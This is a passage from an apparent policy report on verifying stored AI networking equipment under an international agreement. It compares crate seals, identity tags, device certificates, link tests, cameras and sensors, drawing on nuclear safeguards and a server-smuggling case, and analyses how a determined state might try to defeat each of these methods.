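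All of this assumes that the lid is the only way into the crate. Transceivers are small enough to pass through a gap in a slatted crate or a wide mesh, so the crates would have to be solid, preferably steel, with hinges that can't be removed from outside. For nuclear containers, the IAEA has a laser scanner that maps surface dents and scratches and compares them with an earlier scan, which could reveal that someone has cut out a panel and welded it back. The agency also uses laser curtains, which detect anyone entering a defined area, instead of sealing each container of spent fuel. It had installed them at five facilities by the end of 2024, and a similar system could replace the cage seals.

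### Opening crates for maintenance

Some equipment can be damaged if it is left in a sealed crate for long. NVIDIA warns in its manual for the Spectrum-6 SN6000 switches that units full of coolant can deform when the temperature changes, and that long storage in this state can damage internal connections. Customers returning a unit for repair have to drain some of the coolant or fit a hose that gives it room to expand. Either way, the unit should spend no more than 45 days in storage before it reaches NVIDIA's laboratory.

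This limit applies to return shipments, not to storage in general, but an owner could still cite it as a reason for regular access. If 50 of the 500 crates held such switches and each needed attention every 45 days, inspectors would have to account for about 400 authorised openings a year. A better approach would be to agree on a long-term storage method with the manufacturer and have inspectors watch the draining before they seal anything. The warehouse temperature matters too, since NVIDIA allows −40 to 70 °C for shipping drained units but only 5 to 60 °C for filled ones with a hose. The switches also contain a small lithium clock battery, which somebody will eventually have to replace.

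An authorised opening is a good opportunity to swap devices, because the owner's technicians are already handling them and nobody has to explain the missing seal. It also lets the owner discard a seal that someone has already defeated, so inspectors should examine the old seal properly before they accept its removal. After the work, they would confirm that the same devices are going back into the crate, which requires an identity check separate from the seal, and then attach and photograph a new seal.

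Sending an inspector to every opening could get expensive. The nuclear industry has the same problem in Sweden, where operators expect to send casks of spent fuel to a repository almost daily for decades. The 2017 Sandia report *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* looks for ways to let operators handle the seals themselves. The IAEA has let operators either attach seals or remove them, but not both. An operator can close an EOSS seal, for example, as long as an inspector verifies it before anyone removes it.

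For the warehouse, this might mean that an inspector is present when a crate is opened and the owner's staff close it with an electronic seal after the repair. The seal's log would record how long any later opening lasted, and the owner would need to explain why a battery change took three hours. Storing the switches in their own cage would keep most of this maintenance away from the transceivers, which have no coolant and should rarely need attention.

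### What AI hardware researchers expect from seals

Proposals for AI hardware mostly apply seals and enclosures to accelerators that are running. In *Part II* of their report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose adding a small processor that checks how an accelerator is used, inside an enclosure that protects both from tampering. They think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough to verify past use. To restrict the owner's future use as well, the enclosure must also be able to disable the accelerator permanently when someone breaks in.

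Petrie and Aarne think nuclear-style seals and round-the-clock cameras would be fairly simple to adapt. They accept that attackers can apparently beat some of the older seals, but doubt that anyone could do so on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without being noticed. They recommend layering several kinds of protection. Their approach has the same trade-off as the warehouse plan. A large enclosure is quicker to design and deploy, but something inside it is more likely to need repair, and one successful break-in exposes many accelerators.

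Storage removes one of the hardest engineering problems for tamper-evident enclosures, which is cooling the equipment without letting tools in. An accelerator can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure needs a path for air or liquid, but a switch in a warehouse is off and can sit in a closed steel box.

Unlike ordinary seals, the self-disabling version would leave a state that openly seized the warehouse with switches that no longer work. But a false alarm would destroy expensive equipment, and active sensors need batteries that must be maintained. Petrie and Aarne judge that state attackers can probably get through the best current enclosures, though they find it hard to estimate what each additional device would cost the attackers.

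In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya is more pessimistic about relying on any such device. Cankaya assumes that the cheater is a government working with all its domestic companies. The paper calls seals "a helpful layer of defense" but considers full assurance against an opponent with unknown abilities unlikely in the near future, if ever. Cankaya therefore wants cameras, sensors or vetted guards to watch the equipment continuously, and inspectors to check a random sample of any seals.

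Cankaya thinks that a state trying to cheat in secret is easier to deter than one attacking openly, because it has to stay hidden every time. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the losses from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. But Cankaya points out that a state can practice privately on copies of the monitoring equipment and use only the attacks that work reliably.

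Rehearsal could make the warehouse plan much less effective. The 46% chance of catching the theft of 12 crates assumes that the thief makes a noticeable mistake on one seal in twenty. If practice cuts that to one in a hundred, the chance falls to about 11%. If the state has found a method that the inspectors' check cannot detect, using 500 seals instead of one does not improve the chance of catching the theft.

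## How can an inspector tell a stored device from a substitute?

If a thief gets past the seals unnoticed, inspectors can still catch a swap by examining the devices. A recent US criminal case suggests that counting devices and reading labels is not enough.

### The dummy servers

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send restricted AI servers to China. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the indictment. A company in Southeast Asia allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, posing as their end user, while a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas where the real servers were supposed to be,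 to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team, which carried out an audit in August 2025. They allegedly then moved labels and serial-number stickers onto some of them and reused them for a later inspection by the US Department of Commerce. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates that inspection to December 2025.

Most of this is still allegation. On October 8, 2026, Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to defraud the United States. The plea establishes his guilt on those counts, but it does not confirm every detail of the indictment or prove anything against the other two defendants. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw,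 has pleaded not guilty and that the third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, has not appeared in court. Super Micro itself is not a defendant. Sun's sentencing is due in September 2027. Liaw's trial may start in March 2027, according to Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*.

The Justice Department describes the staging as an attempt to pass the checks but doesn't say whether either team was fooled. The alleged reuse of the same replicas suggests that the August audit did not expose them. The replicas could satisfy only an inspector who counted boxes, looked at the hardware and read the labels, because trying to run one would have exposed it immediately.

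In *The Dummy Server Problem* (2026), DUST Identity goes beyond the Justice Department's account and asserts that the auditors had no way of knowing they were looking at props. The company sells physical identity tags for hardware, and it argues that such tags would have made the scheme impossible at the audit stage. That seems right if somebody tags the genuine devices first and the auditors scan the devices instead of the boxes.

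### Numbers, memories and keys

A printed serial number shows only that the expected label is present. It still helps inspectors find bookkeeping mistakes. If the same number appears on devices in two warehouses, at least one of them is mislabeled.

An optical transceiver also has a small memory chip that holds its maker's name, model, serial number and date of manufacture. A switch reads this chip when someone plugs the transceiver in, and an inspector could read it in a few seconds with a handheld reader. But resellers routinely rewrite these fields so that one company's switches will accept another company's transceivers. So the serial number on the chip is not much better evidence than the one on the sticker, although a cheat has to change both.

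Many data-centre switches have a device certificate, which is stronger evidence of identity. The maker puts a secret key in a security chip on the circuit board and signs a certificate for the matching public key. To check a switch, the inspector sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with the secret key, and the inspector verifies the signature against the certificate. The number is different each time, so a substitute can't pass by replaying an earlier answer. With attestation, the chip also signs a fingerprint of the software the switch loaded at startup.

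The signature proves that the inspector is communicating with the right security chip, but not that the rest of the switch is genuine, because someone could move the chip to another board. A dummy with a hidden radio could also relay the inspector's question to the real switch elsewhere, so inspectors would want to run the test in a shielded room.

Inspectors who rely on certificates must also trust the maker. Cankaya notes that hardware attestation depends on the supply chain, and doubts that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, or even their own. Suppose an American company made the switches stored in both an American and a Chinese warehouse. A Chinese owner would need the company's help, or a stolen key, to give a dummy a valid certificate. But the American government could order the company to issue duplicate certificates for its own dummies, so Chinese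 inspectors would have much less reason than American inspectors to rely on the check.

The inspectorate could have each security chip create a new key pair at intake and could record the public key. Inspectors would then no longer need the maker's certificate, but they would still have to rely on the chip to keep the private key secret.

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, derives an identity from tiny manufacturing differences inside a chip. In one common type, each memory cell tends to settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. Inspectors would record the pattern, or the chip's responses to a set of inputs, at intake and compare them later. This requires no stored secret key, but the chip needs power and a built-in way to read the pattern. Like a certificate, a PUF identifies a chip and not the equipment around it. Cankaya's system does not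 rely on either PUFs or hardware signing keys as the only defence against counterfeits.

Inspectors have few electronic ways to identify an ordinary transceiver. Most transceivers have no security chip to query, and nobody can add one to a finished module. Inspectors would have to identify these modules from the outside.

### Tags from arms control

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1980s while negotiating START, a treaty with the Soviet Union to limit long-range nuclear missiles. Inspectors needed to know that each missile they counted was permitted. Tag designers assumed an opponent with an unlimited budget and long periods alone with the tagged item. A government with a warehouse full of sealed switches is in the same position.

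Sandia National Laboratories developed the reflective-particle tag to help inspectors tell an original item from a substitute. A technician mixes flakes of a shiny iron mineral into clear resin and lets it harden on the item. Under a lamp, only some of the flakes reflect light towards the camera, and different flakes light up when the lamp moves. A forger would have to reproduce the positions and angles of thousands of flakes, because a flat copy would show the same spots wherever the light came from.

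*Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components* (Tolk, 1992) gives four principles behind this design. Anyone with the same technology can duplicate a pattern made to a specification. Forgers can copy any surface feature, at least at the magnifications an inspector can use in the field. They can also copy any flat pattern, however complicated. A random pattern with depth is the hardest to copy.

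The tag also has to stay on its item. The same resin glues the tag down and holds the flakes in place, so a solvent that frees the tag destroys the pattern. The resin is also brittle enough to crumble if someone peels it. *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication* (Merkle, Horak and colleagues, 2010) reports tests of a newer epoxy version that sets in about five minutes. When samples were pulled off circuit board, the resin broke before its bond to the board did. On painted steel at −50 °C, the paint failed first. A tag that comes off with its paint might survive a move to another device, so bare metal looks like a better surface.

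Merkle and colleagues also took 1,543 readings of three tags, removing and repositioning the camera each time. The system completed 86% of the readings, and every completed reading matched. Most failures occurred because the software could not read the printed label beside the tag, which a barcode might fix. At a 14% failure rate, an inspector checking a crate of 200 transceivers would have to repeat about 28 readings. The trial used only genuine tags, so it did not measure how often the system would reject a forgery.

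The attacks on the START tags are better evidence of security. *US START TID Development Program* (Fuller, 2006) describes a six-year effort, costing about $30 million, in which one national laboratory typically developed a tag and another tried to defeat it. An early review found no commercial product secure enough. Livermore defeated Sandia's first reflective-particle tag in about 1988 or 1989. Only two methods remained at the end of the programme: an improved version of that tag, and a method that used ultrasound to identify a missile by features of its own casing.

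The treaty used neither method. The parties settled for unique identifiers that each country supplied and applied to its own missiles. Fuller thinks negotiators may have found the high-technology tags too complicated or intrusive, or may have dropped them for political convenience. An AI agreement could also end up without such tags, especially if owners object to foreign inspectors gluing them to equipment the owners hope to reuse.

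In *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept*, DeLand, Glaser and colleagues address this objection for nuclear warheads by keeping the tag separate from the item. The owner would have one tag for each permitted warhead, so inspectors could check the total without touching the warheads. This works for verifying a limit on numbers, but it would not help much in a warehouse, where a dummy could sit next to a genuine tag.

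Copying tags may be less attractive for transceivers than for missiles. Tolk thought an adversary might spend as much as several million dollars per tag in some cases. At $1 million each, copying the tags on the 2,400 transceivers in a dozen crates would cost $2.4 billion. The total could be much lower if an adversary that spent years making the first copy could then make thousands more quickly.

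Size is a more practical difficulty. A typical high-speed transceiver is only about two centimetres wide, and most of it slides into a close-fitting port, so the tag would have to go on the end that stays outside. Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues describe a reader that docks to a frame around the tag. This reader would probably suit a switch better than a transceiver, but they also discuss reading tags without contact.

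### Photographs of the device itself

Inspectors could avoid glue by photographing scratches, casting marks or tool marks on the metal casing. The IAEA has a laser system, developed by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, that identifies cylinders by the fine irregularities in their surfaces. The cylinders hold uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use. A portable unit records the cylinders in advance, and a fixed unit recognises them as they move through the plant, with no inspector present.

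A capable forger could copy such marks, according to Tolk's second principle. The marks also change with wear. Fuller reports that all the START tags based on random surface features had problems withstanding the environment. A transceiver in a padded tray should face less wear than a missile outdoors, but people still have to handle it during inspections.

A close-up photo of the circuit board would be more informative because it identifies the part that performs the device's function. The solder and the placement of components differ slightly from board to board. However, the inspector has to open the device to take the photo. That might be acceptable once for a switch at intake, but it is hardly practical for 100,000 transceivers.

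| Identifier | What a match proves | How it can fail | Needs power? | Needs trust in the maker? | Works on a cheap transceiver? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | The expected label is present | Someone moves or reprints the label | No | No | Yes |
| Data in the module's memory | The expected data is present | Someone rewrites the memory | Yes | No | Yes |
| Device certificate | The right security chip is answering | Someone moves the chip, or the maker issues a duplicate | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
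| PUF | A particular chip is answering | Someone moves the chip | Yes | Yes, in the chip's design | Only if designed in |
| Reflective-particle tag | The original tag is present | Someone copies it, or empties the casing behind it | No | No | Yes, if it fits |
| Image of the casing | The original casing is present | Wear changes it, or someone empties the casing | No | No | Yes |
| Image of the circuit board | The original board is present | Someone removes or damages parts outside the picture | No | No | Only by opening it |

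### A genuine casing with nothing useful inside

With all these methods, an inspector can check whether a device, or some part of it, is the one that inspectors recorded, but not whether it works. An owner could take the laser and circuit board out of a transceiver and return the empty casing with its tag undamaged. An owner could also hand over a genuine but broken switch on the first day, and it would pass every later identity check.

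Testing whether a device works avoids both problems. It also reduces the incentive to steal, because a substitute that carries traffic at full speed is itself networking equipment. Someone with 2,400 spare transceivers that pass the test could connect those to the accelerators instead of stealing 2,400 from the warehouse.

This argument has two gaps. An owner could borrow working devices from another warehouse for the day of the test, which only an identity check would reveal. The IAEA has a similar concern about double counting. The owner could also store worn-out devices that work for ten minutes but would soon fail in a cluster. In many transceivers, the laser needs more current as it ages, and the module reports that current, so a large change from the value at intake would be suspicious.

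The main reason to combine functional tests with tags is that testing function on every visit would take too long. If inspectors test a transceiver at intake and then put a tag across the seam of its casing, a matching, undamaged tag later indicates that it is the same module and that nobody has opened it. Merkle and colleagues were looking into using reflective-particle tags as both identifiers and seals, and noted that inspectors would need to distinguish an accidental scratch from a cut.

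### How good a fake switch can be

Counterfeits sold commercially give some idea of what a cheat could produce. In 2020, the Finnish security company F-Secure published its examination of two counterfeit Cisco Catalyst 2960-X switches. The switches had looked and behaved much like genuine ones, and their owner discovered they were counterfeit only because they stopped working properly after a software update.

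F-Secure found that both units bypassed the checks meant to authenticate their components. One appeared to exploit a previously unknown flaw in the process that should let a switch start only with approved software. Its makers either put a lot of work into copying Cisco's design or had access to confidential engineering documents. F-Secure found no backdoor, and the motive was probably just money. A government trying to fool inspectors would have a much larger budget but would also have to copy newer, more complicated hardware.

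These counterfeits did switch traffic, so they are poor evidence that someone could pass off an empty box. They are better evidence that inspection by eye can miss a counterfeit, since the buyer's own technicians had installed and used them. They also show that a device can appear to pass its own internal checks without being genuine. Inspectors should therefore send their own challenge to the security chip and verify the response on their own computer, instead of relying on a message on the switch's screen.

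A cheaper method is to disguise an old device as a new one. In 2024, a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco equipment. He had imported tens of thousands of devices from China and Hong Kong, many of them older or lower-end models that counterfeiters had altered to look like newer, more expensive ones. Similar equipment in a warehouse would power up, show the right lights and perhaps pass a little traffic, so inspectors would need to test each device at its full declared speed.

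### Weighing, X-rays and link tests

Weighing is quick and needs no unpacking. The IAEA's hanging scale for uranium cylinders is typically accurate to better than 0.1%. With the same accuracy, the weight of a 20-kilogram crate would be uncertain by up to 20 grams, so an inspector could detect a missing 100-gram transceiver. But if the working parts of each module weigh 10 grams, a thief could empty one or two modules without a detectable change in weight. A thief could also empty all 200 modules and replace the missing 2 kilograms with scrap metal. Weighing can therefore catch carelessness, but it adds little against a prepared opponent. Cardboard packaging can also gain or lose weight with the humidity, even when nobody has tampered with the crate.

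An X-ray image shows whether the boards, chips and lasers are in the right places. Inspectors could probably image a tray of transceivers without removing them. A switch is harder to image because large metal heat sinks cover its most important chips. Inspectors cannot use the image to tell a working chip from a burnt-out one of the same shape, and the maker might object to giving them detailed pictures of its designs.

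In a link test, the inspector plugs a transceiver into a tester and runs a short fibre from its output back to its input. The tester sends a known pattern of bits and counts how many come back wrong. Fast links normally make some errors and correct them, and a common limit is about 2 wrong bits in 10,000. A 400 Gb/s module sends 400 billion bits in one second, easily enough to measure its error rate. The inspector spends nearly all the time unpacking the module, cleaning the connector, plugging the module in and waiting for it to start.

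To test a switch, inspectors would loop each port back in the same way and send traffic through all of them at once. This exercises the main switching chip as well as the ports. The switch needs mains power and, if it is liquid-cooled, a working coolant supply. A warehouse may not have a coolant supply, so it makes sense to test liquid-cooled switches in the data centre before anyone drains them, and then have inspectors watch them until they are crated.

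The owner may worry that a foreign test instrument could copy customer settings or plant software. Erasing the settings before the test would prevent copying. To address the worry about planted software, the inspectorate could bring two identical instruments and let the owner choose one to take apart.

### One switch and one crate

Suppose an inspector is checking a switch with 64 ports and a crate of 200 transceivers. The times below are assumptions and include unpacking and repacking. Each transceiver needs 45 seconds to read a serial number, one minute to photograph a tag and 90 seconds of handling for a link test. The tester holds 32 transceivers at a time and needs two minutes per batch.

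| Check | One switch | Crate of 200 transceivers | What a substitute needs to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | 1 minute | 2.5 hours | A copied or moved label |
| Weighing | 3 minutes | 3 minutes for the whole crate | The right weight |
| X-ray | 10 minutes | 20 minutes, in trays | Parts of the right shape in the right places |
| Tag across the casing seam | 2 minutes | 3.3 hours | The original tag, or an excellent copy |
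| Certificate | 15 minutes | Not available on most modules | The original security chip |
| Full-speed link test | 1 hour | 5.2 hours | A working device of the same speed |

Inspectors have time to run all six checks on the switch at intake. The checks take about an hour and a half, plus a few minutes to apply the tag. On later visits, they could photograph the tag in two minutes and power up a switch only if the tag looked wrong or they had picked that unit for a full test.

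Inspectors need a quicker approach for transceivers. Testing all 200 in a crate and spending a minute tagging each one would take about 8.6 hours, slightly more than one person-day. The 500 crates in the example warehouse would take about 535 person-days, or roughly five and a half weeks for a team of 20 working five days a week. Checking the printed serial numbers as well would add little, because the tester can read each module's memory during the link test and the tag gives better evidence afterwards.

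On a later visit, an inspector could weigh one crate, photograph all its tags and run a batch of 32 modules through the tester in a little over four hours. Some modules will have failed without any tampering. If a dead module's tag is intact and matches its record, the most likely explanation is an ordinary fault. If the tag is damaged or doesn't match, inspectors have reason to suspect a swap and should open more crates.

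## What can cameras and other sensors in a warehouse show?

Checking a crate's tags shows what is in it on the day of the visit. Cameras and sensors cover the months between visits, when only the owner's staff are in the building. They are also among the few ways to monitor equipment that is switched off. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how to estimate an accelerator's location from how long it takes to respond to trusted servers, but they note that this does not work while the chip is in a warehouse. The method would also fail for a switch in a crate, which cannot respond to the servers.

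### Making the pictures trustworthy

An inspectorate's camera stays in a building that the monitored state controls. The IAEA therefore keeps the image sensor, the critical electronics and the secret keys in a protected core, with its own tamper alarm, inside a tamper-indicating housing. Technicians from outside the agency can replace other parts of the camera without touching the core.

The camera signs each picture with a secret key, so that changing even one pixel makes the signature invalid. The signed data also include a time or a counter, so that a thief can't pass off old pictures of an undisturbed aisle as current ones. Encryption keeps outsiders from viewing the pictures on the way to the inspectors.

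A valid signature proves that a particular camera took the picture, but the scene could still be staged. A thief might hang a photograph of full shelves in front of the lens. In 2011 the IAEA was developing a laser range finder to detect this, since the photograph would be much closer to the camera than the shelves. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of at least one other, so that the second camera records anyone who interferes with the first. They also worry about AI-generated video replacing a live feed, and suggest adding laser scanners so that a forger has to deceive several independent systems at once.

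A new inspectorate might have trouble buying suitable cameras. Avellar and Grunewald found that IAEA-grade models are not commercially available. They suggest an ordinary security camera with a built-in security chip, but could not confirm that it adds the time or location to its pictures. The IAEA had also looked repeatedly for commercial equivalents and found none it could use without costly changes.

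### Power cuts, lost connections and gaps

Cameras need backup power because a thief could cut the mains. The IAEA's 2011 equipment included a multi-camera system that could run for about 48 hours without outside power and a portable camera that could run for up to 100 days. The lights need batteries too, because the cameras can't record useful images in the dark.

The camera can store pictures on site, transmit them, or do both. Local storage preserves the record if the connection fails, but the host can refuse to hand it over. Iran withheld footage recorded after February 2021, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran*. With remote transmission, the inspectors have a copy of everything sent before the host cuts the connection, and they can treat the loss of signal as a warning.

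Remote systems also send status messages about things like battery charge, temperature, free storage and signs of tampering. The IAEA collects these every night. But as of 2011, a technician's review could be up to three working days late, and inspectors reviewed the pictures only every few weeks. On that schedule, a camera that failed on a Friday night might go unnoticed until Wednesday. A warehouse scheme that needs an alarm within minutes would have to pay for a control room staffed at all hours. The IAEA is developing something closer to this, with near-real-time data analysis for Finland's spent fuel repository and two Japanese facilities.

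A gap in the record means that inspectors do not know what happened in part of the building for a time, but other records can reduce how much they need to check. Suppose a camera fails for three hours, but the electronic seal on the cage below it records no opening. Inspectors could check the crate seals in that cage and open a few crates. If every device in the building failed during a storm, they would have to start by checking all 500 crate seals. How the other parties should react to repeated gaps is harder to decide and depends on how quickly they would need to respond.

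Equipment failures seem to be rare in nuclear safeguards. The IAEA reports availability above 99.9% for its digital cameras, electronic seals and other unattended systems in the year to mid-2025. But it calculates this from the number of failures per use, so the figure doesn't show how long the gaps in monitoring lasted.

### How often to take a picture

IAEA cameras take still pictures, which use less battery power than video and are easier to analyse. The interval between pictures ranges from one second to ten minutes or more. It should be short enough for the camera to photograph a moving item at least twice, because one picture of a pallet in an aisle doesn't show which way it was going.

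The IAEA uses longer intervals between pictures in storage areas, where operators may need to set up a crane to move anything. A warehouse of transceivers needs shorter intervals, because a forklift can take a pallet away in minutes and a person can carry a crate. If a forklift crosses the camera's view in 60 seconds, the camera has to take a picture every 30 seconds to guarantee two pictures of it. At one picture every ten minutes, the forklift has only a one-in-ten chance of appearing at all.

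If a thief took a pallet between pictures, every later picture would still show the empty space. A short interval between pictures matters most for a swap, where the thief puts a similar pallet in the same place.

A camera that takes a picture every 30 seconds produces about 259,000 between quarterly visits, and eight cameras produce about two million. Transmitting them would be cheap. The IAEA's older cameras compressed pictures to as little as 13 kilobytes each. At that size, eight cameras would send about 300 megabytes a day. The IAEA compares the typical running cost of its remote connections to that of home internet.

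The camera can also take extra pictures when something in its view changes, or when another device, such as an electronic seal, sends it a signal. This catches quick movements without filling the record with pictures of motionless crates.

### Finding the few pictures that matter

Versino (2014), in *Evaluation of a Surveillance Review Software based on Automatic Image Summaries*, explains that inspectors receive thousands of images, very few of which are likely to matter. The usual review software flags changes inside areas the inspector has marked on the picture, such as a doorway. This can work well for regular processes, but the inspector has to know in advance where to look. The software would miss a thief moving a crate through an unmarked part of the scene, and a flickering lamp in a marked area might cause repeated false alarms.

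Inspectorates are now replacing this software. *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)*, by Moeslinger, Smejkal and colleagues, presents a successor to a program that inspectors had used for over two decades. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised image review with deep learning at seven Canadian facilities. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that the Centre's own tool cut the events needing focused manual review from 700 to 11 over six months, without missing anything relevant.

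The Joint Research Centre, which built the tool, doesn't describe testing it against someone trying to avoid detection. Inspectors trained the software to recognise relevant activity at nuclear sites, but a thief would try to make their activity look irrelevant. A warehouse inspectorate could check some of the dismissed events by hand, but that would be a weak safeguard. If one of 689 dismissed events had been wrongly dismissed, a random sample of 50 would have only a 7% chance of including it. Staging removals without telling the reviewers, and counting how many they miss, would probably be more useful.

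### A still warehouse and a busy data centre

The IAEA considers cameras most effective in storage areas, where few activities look like someone removing material. In a warehouse of sealed crates, weeks might pass without anyone needing to enter a cage, so seeing a person on camera would justify a phone call to ask why they were there.

People handle equipment more often in a working data centre than in a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 accelerators in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, a site with 100,000 accelerators would have about 450 legitimate replacements a year, and each would look much like a theft on camera. Technicians also replace failed transceivers, which fit in a pocket.

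Routine work can hide the removal of equipment from a warehouse, since cameras can't show whether a crate returning from repair still holds all its equipment. The parties should therefore keep legitimate traffic low, for instance by scheduling all repairs for a few days each year.

### Doors, weights, tags and exits

Other sensors can detect some of what cameras miss. The table is based mostly on how ordinary commercial versions work, and none of these devices has a track record of guarding networking equipment under a treaty.

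| Sensor | Event it records | Common causes of false alarms | How a thief might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door contact | A door opens or closes | Wind, a loose fitting | Hold a magnet against the switch, or cut through a wall |
| Infrared motion sensor | Something warm moves | Heaters, sunlight, animals | Stay behind shelves or a screen |
| Laser curtain | Something crosses a boundary | Birds, dust, a loose pallet cover | Enter from a side it does not cover |
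| Wall sensor | Someone drills or cuts the wall | Passing trucks, building work | Use the door |
| Scale | The load changes | Temperature, a bump from a forklift | Substitute scrap of equal weight |
| Radio tag | A tagged pallet moves or passes a reader | Metal blocking the signal, a flat battery | Leave the tag behind |
| Exit portal | People, vehicles or metal leave | Tools, phones, a refuelled truck | Use another exit, or carry a little at a time |

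The sensors have different weaknesses, so they are more useful together. Someone who cuts through a wall avoids the door contact but should set off the wall sensor. In 2011, the IAEA was evaluating a wall sensor that triggers a camera, which would help inspectors tell a drill from a passing truck.

Seals across a large store can also be linked by radio. The IAEA's 2011 survey of new equipment includes an array of electronic seals that work this way and last four to five years, and describes it as a cost-effective alternative to the agency's usual electronic seal. If the seals were cheap enough to put one on every crate, inspectors could learn that a crate had been opened without waiting for their next visit.

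Exit portals at nuclear sites can detect radiation, but transceivers emit none, so warehouse guards would have to rely on metal detectors, X-rays and scales. A dozen crates hold 2,400 transceivers, which weigh 240 kilograms at 100 grams each. A worker who took ten a day in a lunchbox would need 240 working days to remove them all. A metal detector could catch this, but only if staff leave their phones and tools in lockers. Otherwise it would sound for everyone, and the guards would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

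### What AI proposals ask of cameras

Cameras play a fairly small part in most plans for verifying AI agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six main layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Cameras at data centres are one of 15 supplementary mechanisms. A mechanism belongs to this group if it is very limited in scope, or if a cheater could clearly get around it even when it works well.

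That ranking makes sense for data centres, where the main question is what the chips are computing, which cameras can't show. Cameras should rank higher in a warehouse, where the question is whether the equipment is still there. Baker and colleagues allow for cameras in tracking chips from factory to destruction. An earlier paper by Baker, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), proposes video surveillance of chips in storage and in transit to detect tampering.

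Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors install their own cameras, pointed at the chips, to show that nobody removes, adds or modifies any. They also suggest that the parties jointly monitor a site's perimeter and exits. They rate this as highly feasible and cite START as a precedent.

In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposed combining tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access with verifiable records of who entered and cryptographic proof of what the hardware is running. A warehouse could use the cameras and entry records but not the proof, because its hardware is off. Aarne notes that much of the technology exists, but that governments can't require it or write it into an agreement without precise standards.

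### What the host might not want to show

Governments and companies may object that foreign cameras would reveal secrets. This concern is reasonable in a working data centre, where pictures could show the layout of the racks, the cooling design, customers' names on labels and text on a technician's screen.

Moving the idle equipment to a separate building keeps most sensitive information out of the cameras' view. The cameras would see steel crates whose number and contents the owner has already declared. They would also see the faces and working hours of the staff, so the parties might agree on fixed views, no microphones and no cameras pointed out of the door. A storeroom inside the data centre would be a worse choice, because the cameras would also record people and equipment on their way to other rooms.

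The host might also suspect that the camera is a spying device. For monitoring devices in general, Baker and colleagues suggest simple designs that both sides have examined. The host could scan the devices, take a random sample apart and physically limit how much data they send.

Encryption makes this harder, since the host cannot check a message it can't read. The inspectorate could sign the pictures but not encrypt them until they leave the building. The host could then read each one but not alter it. Status messages are more sensitive. The IAEA warns that an attacker could learn from a report of a failed backup battery when to cut the power, but adds that such a message may need protection only until someone has fixed the fault. The inspectorate could therefore encrypt short status messages of a fixed size and give the host the keys after each repair.

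### One pallet, from shelf to truck

The example warehouse holds 50 pallets of ten crates each in five locked cages. It could have eight cameras: one over each cage, two in the aisle and one at the loading door. A dozen such warehouses would need 96 cameras, about 7% of the number the IAEA operates worldwide. Each cage has an electronic seal, a laser curtain runs along the front of the cages, and each pallet has a radio tag. The loading doorway has a scale in its floor, and the gate has a weighbridge and another camera.

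Now suppose a crew steals one pallet, which holds 2,000 transceivers. The times are guesses.

| Minute | What the crew does | Records it should leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Opens the loading door | The door contact logs the time, and the door camera takes extra pictures |
| 1 | Opens the cage | The electronic seal logs the opening |
| 2 | Lifts the pallet out | The laser curtain logs a crossing, the tag reports movement, and the cage camera shows an empty space from then on |
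| 3 | Drives down the aisle | The aisle cameras take at least two pictures, which show the direction |
| 4 | Passes through the doorway | The floor scale logs the load, and a reader logs the tag |
| 6 | Closes the loading door | The door contact logs the time |
| 8 | Drives out of the gate | The gate camera records the truck, and the weighbridge shows that it is at least 200 kilograms heavier than when it arrived |

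An authorised transfer would leave the same records as an unauthorised one, but the owner would have declared it beforehand. Software could therefore compare each opening with the list of declared work and alert someone when there is no match.

A more careful crew might leave the pallet in place, empty the crates inside the cage and carry the transceivers out in bags. The tag would not move, and the floor scale would record only people. But at five seconds per transceiver, emptying the crates would take nearly three hours. The cage seal would log that the cage was open for that long, and the camera would show people working beside a pallet nobody had permission to touch.

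The crew might also attack the cabinet that stores all these records. If it holds the only copy of each log, one fire or one corrupt technician could destroy the evidence from every sensor. Each device should therefore sign its own records and keep a copy, and the cabinet should have a seal and be in view of a camera.

Theft is hardest to detect during declared maintenance. If the owner has permission to take the pallet to a repair bench for a day, that permitted move could account for every record in the table up to the loading door. The crew could replace the transceivers at the bench, out of the cameras' view, and bring the pallet back at the same weight with the same tag. The records would show which ten crates had left the cage and for how long, but inspectors would have to open those crates to check what was inside.

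## How many devices must inspectors check?

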